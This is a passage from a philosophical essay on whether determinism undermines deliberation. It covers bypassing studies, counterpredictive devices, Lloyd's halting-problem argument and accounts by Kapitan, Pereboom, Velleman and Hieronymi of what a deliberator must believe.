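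Suppose a perfectly reliable oracle tells the patient that she will recover. If she treats recovery as certain whichever option she takes, calling is worth 95 and not calling is worth 100, so the idle conclusion follows again. It is harder to dismiss this time, because she is using knowledge of how things will turn out rather than misreading a table of statistics.

In ordinary life, resignation is often the right response to this kind of knowledge. When a person knows a result before she decides what to do, it is usually because her decision doesn't affect it. For example, an astronomer knows the date of the next eclipse before deciding how to spend that day, and she would be foolish to try to postpone it. The patient's case is unusual because her recovery is certain and also depends on her decision. If she relies on the oracle and doesn't call, she won't recover. The oracle can be right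 only if she calls, so she cannot treat her recovery as settled while she considers not calling.

The question about the doctor is easier than the question of whether a person could have such knowledge of her own future and still deliberate. If all futures were knowable in advance, much ordinary practical thinking might be confused. But determinism doesn't imply that all futures are knowable, and devices like Ismael's are one reason to doubt that they are. A determinist can therefore reject the argument that we should resign ourselves because the future is fixed, without deciding what a person should do if she knows her future.

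### What people take determinism to mean

In 3:16 AM's *Questioning Willusionism*, the philosopher Eddy Nahmias distinguishes determinism from two ideas that people confuse it with. One is fatalism, under which Oedipus would sleep with his mother however hard he tried to avoid it. The other is *bypassing*, his term for the idea that a person would do the same thing regardless of what she thought, wanted or tried to do. Someone who believes this is in effect applying the Idle Argument to her own mind.

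Murray and Nahmias (2012), in *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*, tested whether people make this mistake. In earlier experiments, many people who read about a deterministic universe said that nobody in it could be morally responsible. Philosophers had used such results to argue that incompatibilism, the view that determinism rules out free will, is common sense. Murray and Nahmias suspected that people were reacting to bypassing rather than to determinism.

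Each participant read one of two descriptions. In one, earlier events completely cause everything that happens in a universe, including John's decision to have French fries for lunch. In the other, a universe starts again and again from the same conditions, and everybody makes the same decisions every time. Participants then rated their agreement with statements on a six-point scale. Four statements were about bypassing, for example that a person's decisions have no effect on what she ends up doing, and three were about free will, moral responsibility and blame.

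The more strongly people agreed with the bypassing statements, the less free will and responsibility they attributed to people in the universes described (r = −0.73). The two descriptions also produced different answers about free will and responsibility, and the answers about bypassing statistically accounted for most of that difference. Murray and Nahmias concluded that people deny free will in these universes largely because they think decisions have no effect there. In a further test, they stated explicitly in the first description that bypassing does not occur, but the proportion of people who gave bypassing answers fell only from 66 to 49 per cent. A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog reports that many later studies have replicated the basic finding.

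Rose and Nichols, in *The Lesson of Bypassing*, accept the finding but reverse the explanation. They suggest that people may first judge that nobody in a deterministic universe has free will, and then agree that decisions have no effect because they don't believe anyone there makes real decisions. A correlation between the two judgements fits either order. Rose and Nichols asked 60 people about either a deterministic universe or one in which human decisions are undetermined, and compared the two explanations using statistical models. The model in which judgements about free will come first fitted the answers well, while the model in which bypassing comes first did not. Sixty people is a small sample for this purpose, and the method infers causes from patterns in people's answers without changing either judgement directly.

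Their second experiment is more informative, because it varied the example. All the participants read about a deterministic universe, but the example was either John's decision, John adding 39 and 6 in his head, or an earthquake knocking over a tree. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the cause in their example has no effect in that universe. They also said whether people there make decisions or add numbers, or whether trees there fall over.

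| Example | Average agreement that the cause has no effect | Said that such events don't happen there |
|---|---|---|
| Making a decision | 4.75 | 47% |
| Adding numbers | 3.50 | 12% |
| A tree falling | 2.00 | 0% |

People who denied that decisions happen also tended to say that thoughts and wants have no effect. The 47 per cent figure is startling because the description had just told participants that John decided to have French fries. Some caution is needed because Rose and Nichols recruited 158 people and kept only 95, after removing everyone who failed a simple comprehension check, such as a question about whether everything in the universe is random.

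The philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people to imagine a deterministic universe that contained computers. They tended to reject the claim that the computers' programs and data had no effect on what the computers did. Other researchers similarly found that people think volcanoes in such a universe still depend on the physical processes that come before them. Many people would therefore grant that the values 4, 7 and 5 affect the output of the three-action program, but deny that John's preference for French fries affects his lunch. An example with a machine may not persuade them about people, even if they accept every step of it.

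These studies are good evidence that people readily infer from determinism that decisions make no difference or aren't real, but they cannot show that this inference is correct. Even if everyone in a survey agreed that decisions make no difference in a deterministic universe, the 60 treatable patients would still need a doctor. The surveys also cannot show that every objection to deterministic choice rests on this confusion, because James and Carneades could both accept that decisions have effects and still object that only one decision was ever possible.

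### Does believing in determinism change what people do?

If people confuse determinism with fatalism, learning about determinism might make them behave worse. Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler (2008) tested this in two experiments. In one, people read either a passage by the biologist Francis Crick arguing against free will or a passage from the same book that didn't mention it. In the other, they read and thought about statements for or against free will. In both, those who read the material against free will reported less belief in it and were more willing to cheat on a test. Vohs and Schooler suggested that denying free will may offer "the ultimate excuse to behave as one likes".

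Many similar experiments followed and reported effects on aggression, helping, conformity and punishment, but several later attempts to repeat them failed. Genschow, Cracco, Schneider and colleagues, including Schooler, combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished, in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (2022). Messages against free will lowered belief in free will by 0.29 of a standard deviation and raised belief in determinism by 0.17. These changes are small, and they were larger in the published experiments than in the unpublished ones (0.51 against 0.23 for belief in free will). The team found no evidence that the messages affected behaviour or other attitudes, such as the wish to punish.

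The messages made people believe more strongly in fate, though few of the experiments measured this. The confusion Nahmias describes may therefore also arise when people read ordinary arguments against free will, not only when they answer questionnaires about imaginary universes.

The lack of an effect on behaviour is reassuring, but it doesn't show what would happen to someone thoroughly convinced that her decisions did nothing. A few minutes of reading shifts people's answers on a scale by a fraction of a standard deviation, which is far from thorough conviction. Cheating and punishment are also poor measures of idleness, since both take some effort. Among the earlier findings that Genschow and colleagues list, the closest to deliberation is a 2015 experiment by Alquist and colleagues, in which people with a weakened belief in free will did less counterfactual thinking. That would matter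 to the patient, who has to think about what would happen if she didn't call. But many replications in this field have failed, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

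## Why does determinism not tell an agent what it will decide?

Determinism guarantees only that whether the patient will call the doctor follows from the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at some moment. To learn the answer this way, she would need to know those laws and that state, and calculate what follows from them before she decides.

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, distinguish external from embedded predictability. External predictability means that an observer outside the universe who knew its laws and its state at one time could predict everything that happens in it. Embedded predictability means that some part of the universe, such as a person or a computer, could do the same. They argue that a deterministic universe has external predictability but not embedded predictability. People who make decisions are inside the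 universe, so an outsider's ability to predict their decisions does not help them.

### The red and green box

Ismael's counterpredictive device is a box with a red light and a green light. When somebody enters a prediction of which light will flash, the device flashes the other one. The device involves no randomness, and a beginner could write a program for any ordinary computer that does the same thing, printing 1 after reading 0 and 0 after reading 1.

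Suppose a deterministic world contains such a box and what Ismael calls a natural oracle, a part of the world that can predict all later events from its knowledge of the past. An experimenter asks the oracle which light will flash and types the answer into the box. The box flashes red if the answer is "green" and green if it is "red", so either answer causes events that make it false. A faster oracle would do no better, because the box always receives the prediction before it acts.

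Ismael compares this with a rocket imagined by the philosopher John Earman. The rocket can fire a probe into its own past, and it does so unless a safety switch is on. The switch comes on if the rocket detects the probe arriving. So the rocket fires the probe only if it doesn't fire it. In time-travel stories, an accident often prevents this kind of contradiction, as when a man who goes back to kill his grandfather slips on a banana peel. Accidents could also prevent it in a deterministic world if the oracle always miscalculated or the box always jammed at the right moment. But nothing in ordinary deterministic laws would ensure such a series of accidents. Anyone can build the box, so Ismael rejects the assumption that determinism makes a natural oracle possible.

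Rummens and Cuypers allow their predictor unlimited precision and computing power, and it still can't give the box a correct prediction. So the oracle's failure isn't explained by the problems real predictors have, such as small measurement errors that grow quickly in chaotic systems like the weather.

### What an oracle would have to know

Ismael argues that no part of the world can learn the complete state that determines the future. In Newton's physics, an oracle could list the position and motion of every body it had ever detected, and the list would still not determine what happens next, because the pull of an undetected body might change the result. The oracle would also need to know that its list is complete, which it can't establish by adding more items.

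Special relativity makes the difficulty easier to see, because no signal travels faster than light. Suppose the oracle makes its prediction at noon and the box flashes one second later. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres in a second, so light from an explosion 200,000 kilometres away at noon arrives after two thirds of a second, in time to affect the flash. The oracle could not have taken the explosion into account, because no signal from it had arrived by noon. Predicting earlier wouldn't help, because an event can always depend on influences that haven't reached the predictor when it makes its prediction.

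Ismael also draws a stronger conclusion. Because observers in relative motion can disagree in relativity about whether the explosion came before or after the prediction, she denies that it had "already" happened and that the news was merely late. Someone who rejects this view of time can still accept that the news had not arrived.

Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, objects that the explanation covers too few cases. An oracle that had gathered every relevant fact, but could not be certain of this, might guess that its list was complete. If the guess was right, the oracle would have the correct state and laws, and the box would still falsify its prediction. Dorst also describes a small universe with rules like those of the Game of Life and clearly labelled edges, whose inhabitants could explore every cell. If they can't know that they have seen everything, the standard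 for knowledge is so strict that, as Dorst points out, nobody could know that there is no gold cube heavier than 100 million kilograms.

Dorst prefers to explain the oracle's failure with Humeanism, the view that laws of nature are summaries of everything that ever happens. Those events include the oracle's prediction and the flash that falsifies it, so no true summary could have led the oracle to that prediction. Dorst concedes that this explanation works only if there are no facts yet about the future, which is a lot to assume in order to explain one simple device.

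The objection is less of a problem for the claim that determinism doesn't tell an agent what it will decide, because determinism supplies neither knowledge nor lucky guesses. But the small universe suggests that Ismael's limit on information depends on what the world is like, and the box would make a predictor fail even where that limit didn't apply. The remaining obstacle is the connection between the prediction and what it predicts.

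### Which agents can hear a true prediction?

Philosophers had studied this connection long before Ismael. Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a physical predictor cannot contain enough information about itself to predict its own future accurately. In the 1960s, Donald MacKay argued that a person's choice remains "logically indeterminate" until she makes it, even if her brain is a mechanism. Michael Scriven (1965) imagined an agent that has the same information as its predictor, works out the prediction, and does the opposite. He concluded that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable.

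As Rummens and Cuypers reply, this goes too far. An outside observer could still infer what Scriven's agent will do. Nor does the example depend on anything special about human beings, since a box with two lights can defy predictions too. They reduce the puzzle to an equation. Let f(p) be what an agent does after it receives the prediction p. The prediction comes true only if

`f(p) = p`

Whether any prediction satisfies this equation depends on how the agent responds to predictions. The table shows three versions of the three-action program, each of which receives a prediction before it chooses. A, B and C are still worth 4, 7 and 5.

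| Prediction received | Defiant: outputs the best action other than the predicted one | Compliant: outputs the predicted action | Indifferent: ignores the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | B |
| B | C | B | B |
| C | B | C | B |
| Predictions that come true | None | A, B and C | B |

All three programs are deterministic, but only the defiant one makes every prediction it receives false. A predictor can announce B to the indifferent program and be right. With the compliant program, A, B and C would all come true if announced, so knowing how the program responds doesn't help the predictor choose between them.

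Ismael describes similar extremes with two questions to a computer. It can't correctly answer "Is the answer that is about to appear on your screen 'no'?", but any answer it gives to "What answer is about to appear on your screen?" will be right.

Rummens and Cuypers regard the compliant agent as an exception and expect that equations of this form will generally have no solution. In simple cases, however, most of the possible patterns of response allow a true prediction. With three actions, each of the three predictions could lead to any of three outputs, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 patterns. No prediction comes true if each one leads to one of the other two actions, which happens in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns. In the remaining 19, at least one prediction would come true. This count doesn't show how common each pattern is among real agents, but an agent doesn't have to be especially cooperative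 to receive a true prediction.

An agent can dislike being predictable and still do what somebody predicted. Suppose a program values action B at 7 and action C at 5, and subtracts 1 point from whichever action it is told it will choose. If it is told B, the value of B falls to 6, so it still outputs B and the prediction comes true. If it subtracts 3 points instead, B falls to 4 and the program outputs C. Rummens and Cuypers give a human example in which someone predicts that a man will help his neighbour fix a garden shed. If the man sees no good reason not to help, he can hear the prediction and still help.

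In *Author Response to Commentaries*, Ismael (2024) uses "interference" for cases in which a representation helps to determine the fact it represents. She distinguishes this from ignorance, as when something blocks a person's view, and from disturbance, as when a cyclist lets out some air while checking a tyre's pressure. The tyre had a definite pressure before the cyclist touched it, whereas the box's next flash depends on which prediction somebody enters.

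One of her examples is an election forecast that affects how people vote. An accurate public forecast is sometimes still possible despite such interference. Suppose a candidate would win 60 per cent of the vote without a published forecast, but loses one point for every five points the forecast gives her, because confident supporters stay at home. If a newspaper forecasts 60 per cent, she gets 60 − 12 = 48. If it forecasts 50 per cent, she gets 60 − 10 = 50, and the forecast is correct. The red and green box has no intermediate setting that would make an accurate forecast possible.

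### Predictions that stay secret

The defiant program can only defy predictions that it receives or works out. If nobody enters a prediction, anyone who knows its code can work out what it will do. *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens, 2022) explains that a predictor can even calculate the right answer and store it in memory, but can't reveal it to the program without making it false.

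Rummens and Cuypers describe a predictor that has to print 0 or 1 as its prediction of an agent's choice, where the agent will choose the opposite of what is printed. If the predictor can find no answer that will come true, it prints 0 by default. Anyone who knows this can work out that the agent will choose 1. The predictor can work this out too, but the prediction it prints is still wrong.

*Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that none of this implies anything about whether deterministic systems are predictable. That seems right for predictions kept secret from the agent, but a person who predicts her own decision can't keep the prediction from herself. If she would act against any prediction she came to believe, she can't settle on a true one before she acts, although an observer who doesn't tell her the prediction may know what she will do.

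### Can an agent calculate its own decision?

Most people don't go against every prediction they hear, so this barrier won't usually stop them from predicting themselves. An agent still needs a way to make the prediction, and an obvious one is to simulate itself.

An agent that starts by simulating itself completely never reaches a decision. Suppose a programmer makes the three-action program simulate the whole program before evaluating anything. The simulated program starts with the same instruction, so it has to simulate another copy, which has to simulate another, and none of them ever evaluates A.

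The programmer can avoid this by leaving the new instruction out of the simulated copy. The copy then evaluates A, B and C and returns B. The original now has a correct prediction of its output, but it got the prediction by running the same evaluations it would use to choose. If it then evaluates the options itself, it will have done six evaluations when three would have been enough.

In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd tries to prove more generally that no single method can tell, for every decider and every problem, whether the decider will reach a decision and what it will be. A decider is anything that makes decisions, and Lloyd treats it as a program that receives a problem and either answers yes or no or runs forever without answering. He extends Alan Turing's proof from the 1930s that no single program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell,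 for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop.

Real decisions usually have deadlines, so Lloyd also considers deciders whose silence at the deadline counts as "no". A general method does exist for these, since a predictor can run the decider until the deadline and see what happens. Lloyd's proof that no general method can always finish within the deadline goes roughly like this:

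1. Suppose that some method predicts every decider correctly and always finishes in time.
2. A programmer uses this method to build a contrary decider. When it receives the code of any decider, it predicts how that decider would answer if its own code were the problem, and then gives the opposite answer.
3. The contrary decider also finishes in time, so the method has to predict it correctly too.
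4. The programmer now gives the contrary decider its own code. If the method predicts "yes", the decider answers "no". If the method predicts "no", it answers "yes".
5. So no such method exists.

The contrary decider is a software version of the red and green box. Lloyd concludes that nobody, including the decider herself, can know in general what she will decide without going through a process at least as involved as deciding. This conclusion goes well beyond the proof, which is about methods that must work for every decider, including ones programmed to defeat them.

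Predicting one particular program that is known to finish is much easier. Anybody can compare 4, 7 and 5 and see that the program will output B. The prediction can also take less time than running the program. If someone edits the program to count to a million before each comparison, it will still output B, and a reader who sees that the counting makes no difference can skip it. The halting problem therefore doesn't stop an outsider from computing what a given terminating program will do, and it doesn't show that a given person can't predict her next decision.

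Lloyd accepts that some decisions are predictable, and one of his own stories is an example. For years he and his wife went to lunch at Josie's in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and always order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew what he would order because she remembered the previous lunches, so she didn't have to simulate his deliberation.

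Lloyd could remember them too, so nothing in his theorem prevented him from making the same prediction. Yet his proposed test for whether someone will believe in her own free will includes the question "Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?" If she has already said that a computer could simulate the steps of her reasoning and that she can model her own behaviour, Lloyd says she is lying if she answers yes. But he could have honestly answered that he could usually predict his own decisions at Josie's.

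Ismael thinks Lloyd misidentifies the difficulty. Even if a person could simulate her decision quickly, she could use the result to do the opposite, and a solution to the halting problem wouldn't change that. This applies to someone willing to defy the result. A program indifferent to the result, given a fast enough simulator, would compute that it was going to output B and then output B. For such a program, Lloyd is right to focus on computing time, though a shortcut or a faster computer may remove that obstacle.

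Lloyd attributes the feeling of freedom to people's inability to predict their own decisions, whereas Blum and Blum attribute it to recognizing that there are choices and that selecting one takes more thinking. On their account, Lloyd could have felt free while reading the menu even if he had suspected what he would order. This leaves open whether he would still have been deciding.

### What foreknowledge would add

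Ted Chiang's "Story of Your Life" (1998) and its 2016 film adaptation, *Arrival*, help show how much an agent would gain if it knew its future. In the story, the linguist Louise Banks learns the written language of the heptapods, aliens who experience all events at once. She begins to experience her own life in a similar way, including the death of a daughter she has not yet conceived.

The heptapods live under the same laws of physics as humans. A physicist explains to Louise that a ray of light passing from air into water takes the fastest route between its two end points, a rule known as Fermat's principle. People can also describe the ray step by step, as reaching the water and changing direction there. Humans in the story find the step-by-step description more natural, while heptapods start from the whole path. The physicists prove that the two kinds of mathematics are equivalent. So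 the humans' world is just as deterministic as the heptapods', but humans still don't know what they will do tomorrow.

Louise then imagines a woman who finds the Book of Ages, which records every past and future event. The woman reads that she will bet $100 on a horse called Devil May Care later that day and win twenty times as much. She is contrary, so she decides not to bet. She corresponds to the defiant program in the table, and no entry about her next action can be true if she reads it first. People usually conclude that the book can't exist, or that nobody can have access to it. Louise wonders instead whether knowing the future might change a person and make her feel obliged to act exactly as she knew she would.

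That change would make the woman compliant. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (1968) had similarly suggested a deterministic universe in which a man reads the complete book of his own life without making it false. Rummens and Cuypers accept that such a universe is possible, but point out that determinism alone doesn't guarantee it. The book must also contain only predictions that the man will fulfil after reading them.

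Actions can still matter when they are known in advance. The heptapods already know everything that they will say, but Louise explains that they talk anyway because their speech is performative, which means that they do something by saying it. Everyone at a wedding knows that the minister will pronounce the couple husband and wife, but the couple aren't married until the minister says the words. Similarly, the heptapods' knowledge of a conversation can be true only if the conversation takes place, and the oracle that promised the patient her recovery could be right only if she called the doctor.

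Foreknowledge changes what the heptapods use conversation for, since they have nothing to learn from it. The humans notice that the heptapods never ask questions. Louise comes to think that knowing the future is incompatible with freedom of choice, and that those who know it never act against what they know. Chiang said in an interview that Louise has no choice, but that nobody is forcing her to act against her will.

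The essay *‘Story Of Your Life’ Is Not A Time-Travel Story* argues that Louise never sees the future. On this reading, she is telling the story afterwards, and the aliens' language has changed how she thinks about her life. When she gives her daughter the term "non-zero-sum game", for example, she is remembering a meeting from before the daughter was born. She also never finds out why the aliens leave. The essay's other evidence is that she doesn't prevent the climbing accident that kills her daughter, though a simple reminder might have been enough. That point is weaker than the others, because someone who had become compliant in the way Louise describes wouldn't set the reminder.

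According to the essay, the film makes Louise's foreknowledge literal and drops the discussion of Fermat's principle. Ismael's distinction between information *about* the future and information *from* the future fits this difference. An astronomer who calculates the next eclipse from present positions and physical laws has information about the future. Someone with a working crystal ball would have information from the future, which no calculation from the past could replace. The film gives Louise something like the crystal ball, which determinism alone does not provide.

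## Must an agent be unsure what it will do in order to decide?

From his earlier lunches at Josie's, Lloyd could have predicted that he would order the half plate of chile rellenos. If he had made this prediction on the way to the restaurant, it is not obvious that he would have had anything left to decide when he opened the menu. That depends on what a person has to take for granted about the future while she deliberates. Philosophers generally agree that she must treat it as open, but they have meant at least three things by "open". In Lloyd's case they would be:

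- He believes that nothing has yet determined what he will order.
- He is not certain what he will order.
- He believes that what he orders depends on what he decides.

A person can be unsure what he will do without believing that the past leaves it open or that it depends on what he decides. A determinist on his first visit to Josie's may have no idea what he will order and still believe that the past has already determined it. A prisoner waiting for his dinner may have no idea what he will eat, but he doesn't think it depends on anything he decides.

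An agent that chooses by comparing actions has to treat each action as one it might still take. If this required believing that its choice is undetermined, every deterministic agent that deliberates would be relying on a false belief.

### A room with two doors

According to the philosopher Dana Nelkin, the claim that rational deliberation presupposes a belief in freedom is a rare point of agreement in the free will debate, as *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis* reports. In her dissertation, *Rational Deliberation and the Sense of Freedom* (1995), she even argues from this sense of freedom that rational deliberators really are free. But philosophers disagree about exactly what a deliberator must believe.

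Peter van Inwagen, a leading defender of incompatibilism, held that people who deliberate about whether to do A or B show by their behaviour that they believe both actions are within their power. He also thinks that determinism would leave only one of the actions within their power. Levy's *Determinist deliberations* describes the resulting charge that determinists who deliberate have inconsistent beliefs, because they profess determinism while their deliberation shows that they believe it is false.

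Van Inwagen supported this with the example of a man in a room with two doors. The man believes that one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but he has no idea which is which. Van Inwagen asks readers to try to imagine him deliberating about which door to leave by. Nelkin comments that the man could deliberate about which door to try, or which handle to jiggle, but apparently not about which door to open.

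This is awkward for determinists because their own situation looks so similar. A determinist choosing between two streets believes that one of them is closed to her, in the sense that the past and the laws of nature guarantee that she won't take it, but she doesn't know which. If the man in the room can't deliberate, it seems she can't either.

### Kapitan's hiker and Nadia's ice cream

Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, looked for a more modest account of what deliberators believe. His example is a hiker who stops at a fork in the path. A companion asks whether he can take either path, and he says yes, depending on which one he chooses. She then asks whether he is aware of anything that will cause him to choose one of them. He says no, and that as far as he can tell it is entirely up to him.

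Kapitan turned these answers into two conditions. The hiker treats the left path as open if and only if he presumes:

1. that he would take it if and only if he chose to, and
2. that none of his own beliefs, alone or together, settle whether he will take it.

According to van Inwagen, a deliberator must believe that the entire past leaves his choice unsettled, but Kapitan thinks a deliberator need only presume that his own beliefs leave it unsettled. A determinist can consistently presume this, since he knows very little about the past.

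The man in the room doesn't meet condition 1. He doesn't presume that he would leave by the left door if he chose to, because it may be the locked one. Kapitan can therefore agree that the man can't deliberate about which door to leave by, without attributing this to his belief that one alternative is closed.

A second example supports this diagnosis. Nadia is choosing among 32 flavours in an ice cream shop. An astrologer has convinced her that there is one flavour that she is already determined not to choose, but she doesn't know which. Like the man in the room, she thinks that one of her alternatives is closed. Yet it would be absurd for her to go without ice cream for that reason. She would get any flavour she chose, and the only reason she won't get the excluded one is that she won't choose it. Kapitan thinks her deliberation would make just as much sense if she became a full determinist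 and believed that she was already determined to choose one particular flavour.

The charge of inconsistency also relies on confusing the lack of a belief with belief in its opposite. A determinist believes that whatever he does is determined. But while he deliberates, he doesn't know that he will take the left path, so he doesn't believe that he is determined to take it. Someone may wrongly conclude that he believes he is *not* determined to take it, which would contradict his determinism. Kapitan suspected that this confusion explains some of the appeal of van Inwagen's position.

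In a related argument, the philosopher Carl Ginet claimed that a deliberator must believe her choice will be effective, and that determinism makes all choices ineffective. Kapitan replied that this depends on what "ineffective" means. If it means that the choice isn't an essential factor in what happens, determinists have no reason to think their choices ineffective. If it only means that something determined the choice, Ginet still has to show why a deliberator must believe her choice is effective in that sense.

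### Pereboom's two conditions

Caruso (2020) more directly defends the view that determinists can deliberate, in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*. He reports that he deliberated one morning about what to wear, considering the weather and whom he might see, while believing in determinism. He says he is more certain of both facts than of any philosophical argument against them.

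This shows that determinists can deliberate, which few people would deny. Van Inwagen argues instead that their beliefs are inconsistent when they deliberate. To answer him, Caruso needs to say what a rational deliberator must believe and show that determinism doesn't conflict with those beliefs. He adopts two conditions from Derk Pereboom's *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* (2014).

*Epistemic openness.* To deliberate rationally among several distinct actions, an agent must meet both of these requirements for each action:

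- She is not certain that she will do it, and not certain that she won't.
- Her doing it is consistent with every proposition that is settled for her in this context. If it is in fact inconsistent with one of them, she must not believe that it is.

A proposition is *settled* for an agent if she believes it and disregards any doubt she has about it, for example so that she can get on with deliberating.

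To deliberate rationally about whether to do A1 or A2, an agent must believe that if her deliberation led her to judge A1 best, then under normal conditions she would do A1 on the basis of that deliberation. She must believe the same about A2. This requirement is called *deliberative efficacy*.

The man in the room satisfies the openness condition, because he isn't certain about either door. But he fails the efficacy condition, because he might judge the left door best and find it locked. Caruso satisfied both conditions when he chose his shirt, because he didn't know which shirt he would pick and believed he would put on whichever one he judged best.

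*Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2019) objects that Pereboom still can't explain why deliberation would be irrational in one scenario and appropriate in the other. One could press this kind of worry by pointing out that if determinism is true, Caruso was bound not to judge the other shirts best. His belief about what he would do if he judged them best would then concern something that could never happen, and it may seem no better than the prisoner's belief that he could leave if the wall weren't there.

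But changing the person's judgement would still have different effects in the two cases. If neuroscientists altered the man in the room so that he judged it best to use the locked door, he would still be in the room, whereas if they altered Caruso so that he judged a different shirt best, he would wear that shirt. This difference doesn't depend on whether anything determined the original judgements.

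Knowles (2025), in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, gives another reason to doubt that a deliberator needs van Inwagen's strong belief. Determinism rules out what Knowles calls "all-in" possibility, or possibility with the laws of nature and every detail of the past held fixed. When we say what people can do, we usually hold fewer facts fixed, so a hiker who thinks he can take either path need not be thinking about all-in possibility.

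Knowles denies that a compatibilist can base free will on the agent's limited knowledge: "Freedom is not contingent on ignorance." This is a fair objection to using the openness condition to show that people are free or deserve blame. But Caruso uses the condition only to show that a determinist can deliberate without contradicting himself, which doesn't require a theory of free will.

### Deliberating about what one already knows

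A deliberator therefore doesn't have to believe that her choice is undetermined. But under Pereboom's openness condition, she still must not be certain what she will choose, and some earlier philosophers required more ignorance than that.

Ginet and Richard Taylor argued that a person can't deliberate about whether to do something if she already knows that she will do it, because the question is already settled for her. Ginet added that deciding means passing from uncertainty to a kind of knowledge, which someone who already has that knowledge can't do. Taylor recognised that, by his own reasoning, she couldn't deliberate even if she only believed beforehand that she would take a particular option.

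The argument is attractive because people who know what they will do have usually already decided to do it. Once the hiker has decided to go left, he may still think about the view from the other path, but he is no longer deliberating about whether to go left unless he begins to doubt his choice.

Kapitan found an exception. At 10 in the morning, Mr. Hawkins decides to take his son bowling at 3 in the afternoon, and asks his secretary to remind him at 2.45. At 2.44 he has forgotten the plan and starts deliberating about whether to play golf or go bowling. A minute later, his secretary reminds him and he readily agrees that he is going bowling. Kapitan thinks this ready agreement shows that Hawkins believed and intended all along that he would go bowling, even while he was deliberating about it.

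Kapitan responded by weakening the requirement so that a deliberator may have a belief about what she will do, as long as she *presumes* that she has none. Hawkins meets this requirement at 2.44. His example helps less with Lloyd on his way to lunch, because Hawkins can deliberate only while he isn't thinking of what he knows. Kapitan accepted that a being who knew everything could not deliberate.

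### Velleman's freedom from the evidence

In *Epistemic freedom*, the philosopher David Velleman (1989) offers an explanation of the feeling of freedom that doesn't require ignorance, even the kind that comes from forgetting. He defines epistemic freedom as the freedom to affirm any one of several incompatible propositions without risk of being wrong.

*Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* (Fernandes 2016) explains the idea with the example of Tamsin, who is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading. Velleman thinks agents have a standing, perhaps unconscious, desire to know what they are doing as they begin to do it. This gives Tamsin some extra motivation to do whatever she expects to do. Suppose her motivation to go to bed has a strength of 6, her motivation to read has a strength of 5, and expecting to do either one adds 2 to her motivation to do it.

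| What Tamsin expects | Strength of going to bed | Strength of reading | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| To go to bed | 8 | 5 | Goes to bed |
| To read | 6 | 7 | Reads |

Either expectation would come true if she formed it. On Velleman's theory, to decide is to form such a self-fulfilling belief while knowing that it is self-fulfilling. Her freedom has limits. If reading had a strength of only 3, expecting to read would raise it to 5, and she would still go to bed. Within those limits, she resembles the compliant version of the three-action program, which fulfils any prediction it receives.

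Velleman argued that Tamsin would have this freedom even if she had conclusive evidence of what she was going to do. He adapted an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a doctor says where a nurse will take a patient and the nurse follows the doctor's word. The doctor may know where the patient will go, but he also knows that if he named a different room, the nurse would go there instead, so he would still be right. Velleman thinks people have the same licence to affirm any of several things about what they will do, and that they mistake it for a freedom that determinism would rule out.

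Fernandes objects that a belief isn't justified just because it would be true once someone had formed it. Tamsin's young son Carlo has noticed that he always gets the Christmas present he expects, because his mother finds out what he expects and buys it. If he came to believe he was getting a toy bear, he would get one. But before he forms a belief, he has no evidence that he is getting a bear rather than a train, so he isn't justified in believing either. Tamsin is in the same position before she decides.

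The objection damages Velleman's claim that a decision is a justified belief of this kind. Fernandes prefers accounts on which people feel free partly because they don't know what they will decide, such as the one suggested by the philosopher Isaac Levi's work, though she doesn't fully defend such an account. Despite her criticism, the doctor can be certain where the patient will go, and what happens can still depend on what he says.

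### Certain, but still in need of a decision

*Prediction and Decision*, by the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi, focuses on this combination. It begins with a tennis player who might ask whether she will lose or whether *to* lose. She answers the first question with evidence, such as her opponent's better serve, and the second with reasons for throwing the match. She may end up expecting to lose either way, but she has made a prediction in the first case and a decision in the second.

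Soteriou, in *Determining the Future*, describes how people treat predictions and decisions differently. Someone who predicts that the tide will come in at noon needs new evidence before she can drop the prediction, but someone who has decided to swim at noon can drop the assumption that she will swim just by changing her plans. The person who predicts the tide can also wait for it to come in, whereas the person who has decided to swim has to get into the water.

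In one of Hieronymi's cases, adapted from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, neuroscientists control a volunteer's thoughts through a chip implanted in her brain. They tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, and she believes them. But for her to walk intentionally, they must make her *decide* to walk, and predicting that she will decide is not yet deciding.

Many philosophers in the Kantian tradition would conclude that the volunteer has to set her prediction aside in order to decide. Hieronymi thinks this confuses an outcome that is certain with one that no decision affects.

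| | No decision affects it | It depends on a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | A person will die someday | A witness will tell the truth, and is sure that her resolve will hold |
| Uncertain | A genetic condition has a 30 per cent chance of becoming fatal, whatever the patient does | Nadia will order one of 32 flavours |

The patient with the genetic condition doesn't know what will happen, yet it would be unreasonable for her to try to decide whether the condition will develop. Uncertainty therefore isn't enough to make a decision reasonable. The witness knows what will happen, but she still has to decide, like the patient whom the oracle promised a recovery. A decision is pointless when nothing depends on it, which can be true or false whether or not the outcome is certain.

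An opponent might reply that a decision always involves alternatives, and that nobody certain of one outcome can take the alternatives seriously. Hieronymi agrees that anyone deciding whether to walk could answer "yes" or "no". But someone who works out whether two times two is four rejects the answer "no" without imagining that it might be correct. Similarly, a parent can decide to reassure her child without picturing a future in which she does not.

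The strongest objection to the witness's case is that her certainty may result from a decision she has already made. If she is sure that she will tell the truth because she has reviewed her reasons and made up her mind, then she was never both certain and undecided. Hieronymi concedes that if a woman tries to predict her own choice from the considerations she expects to convince her, they may convince her while she is making the prediction.

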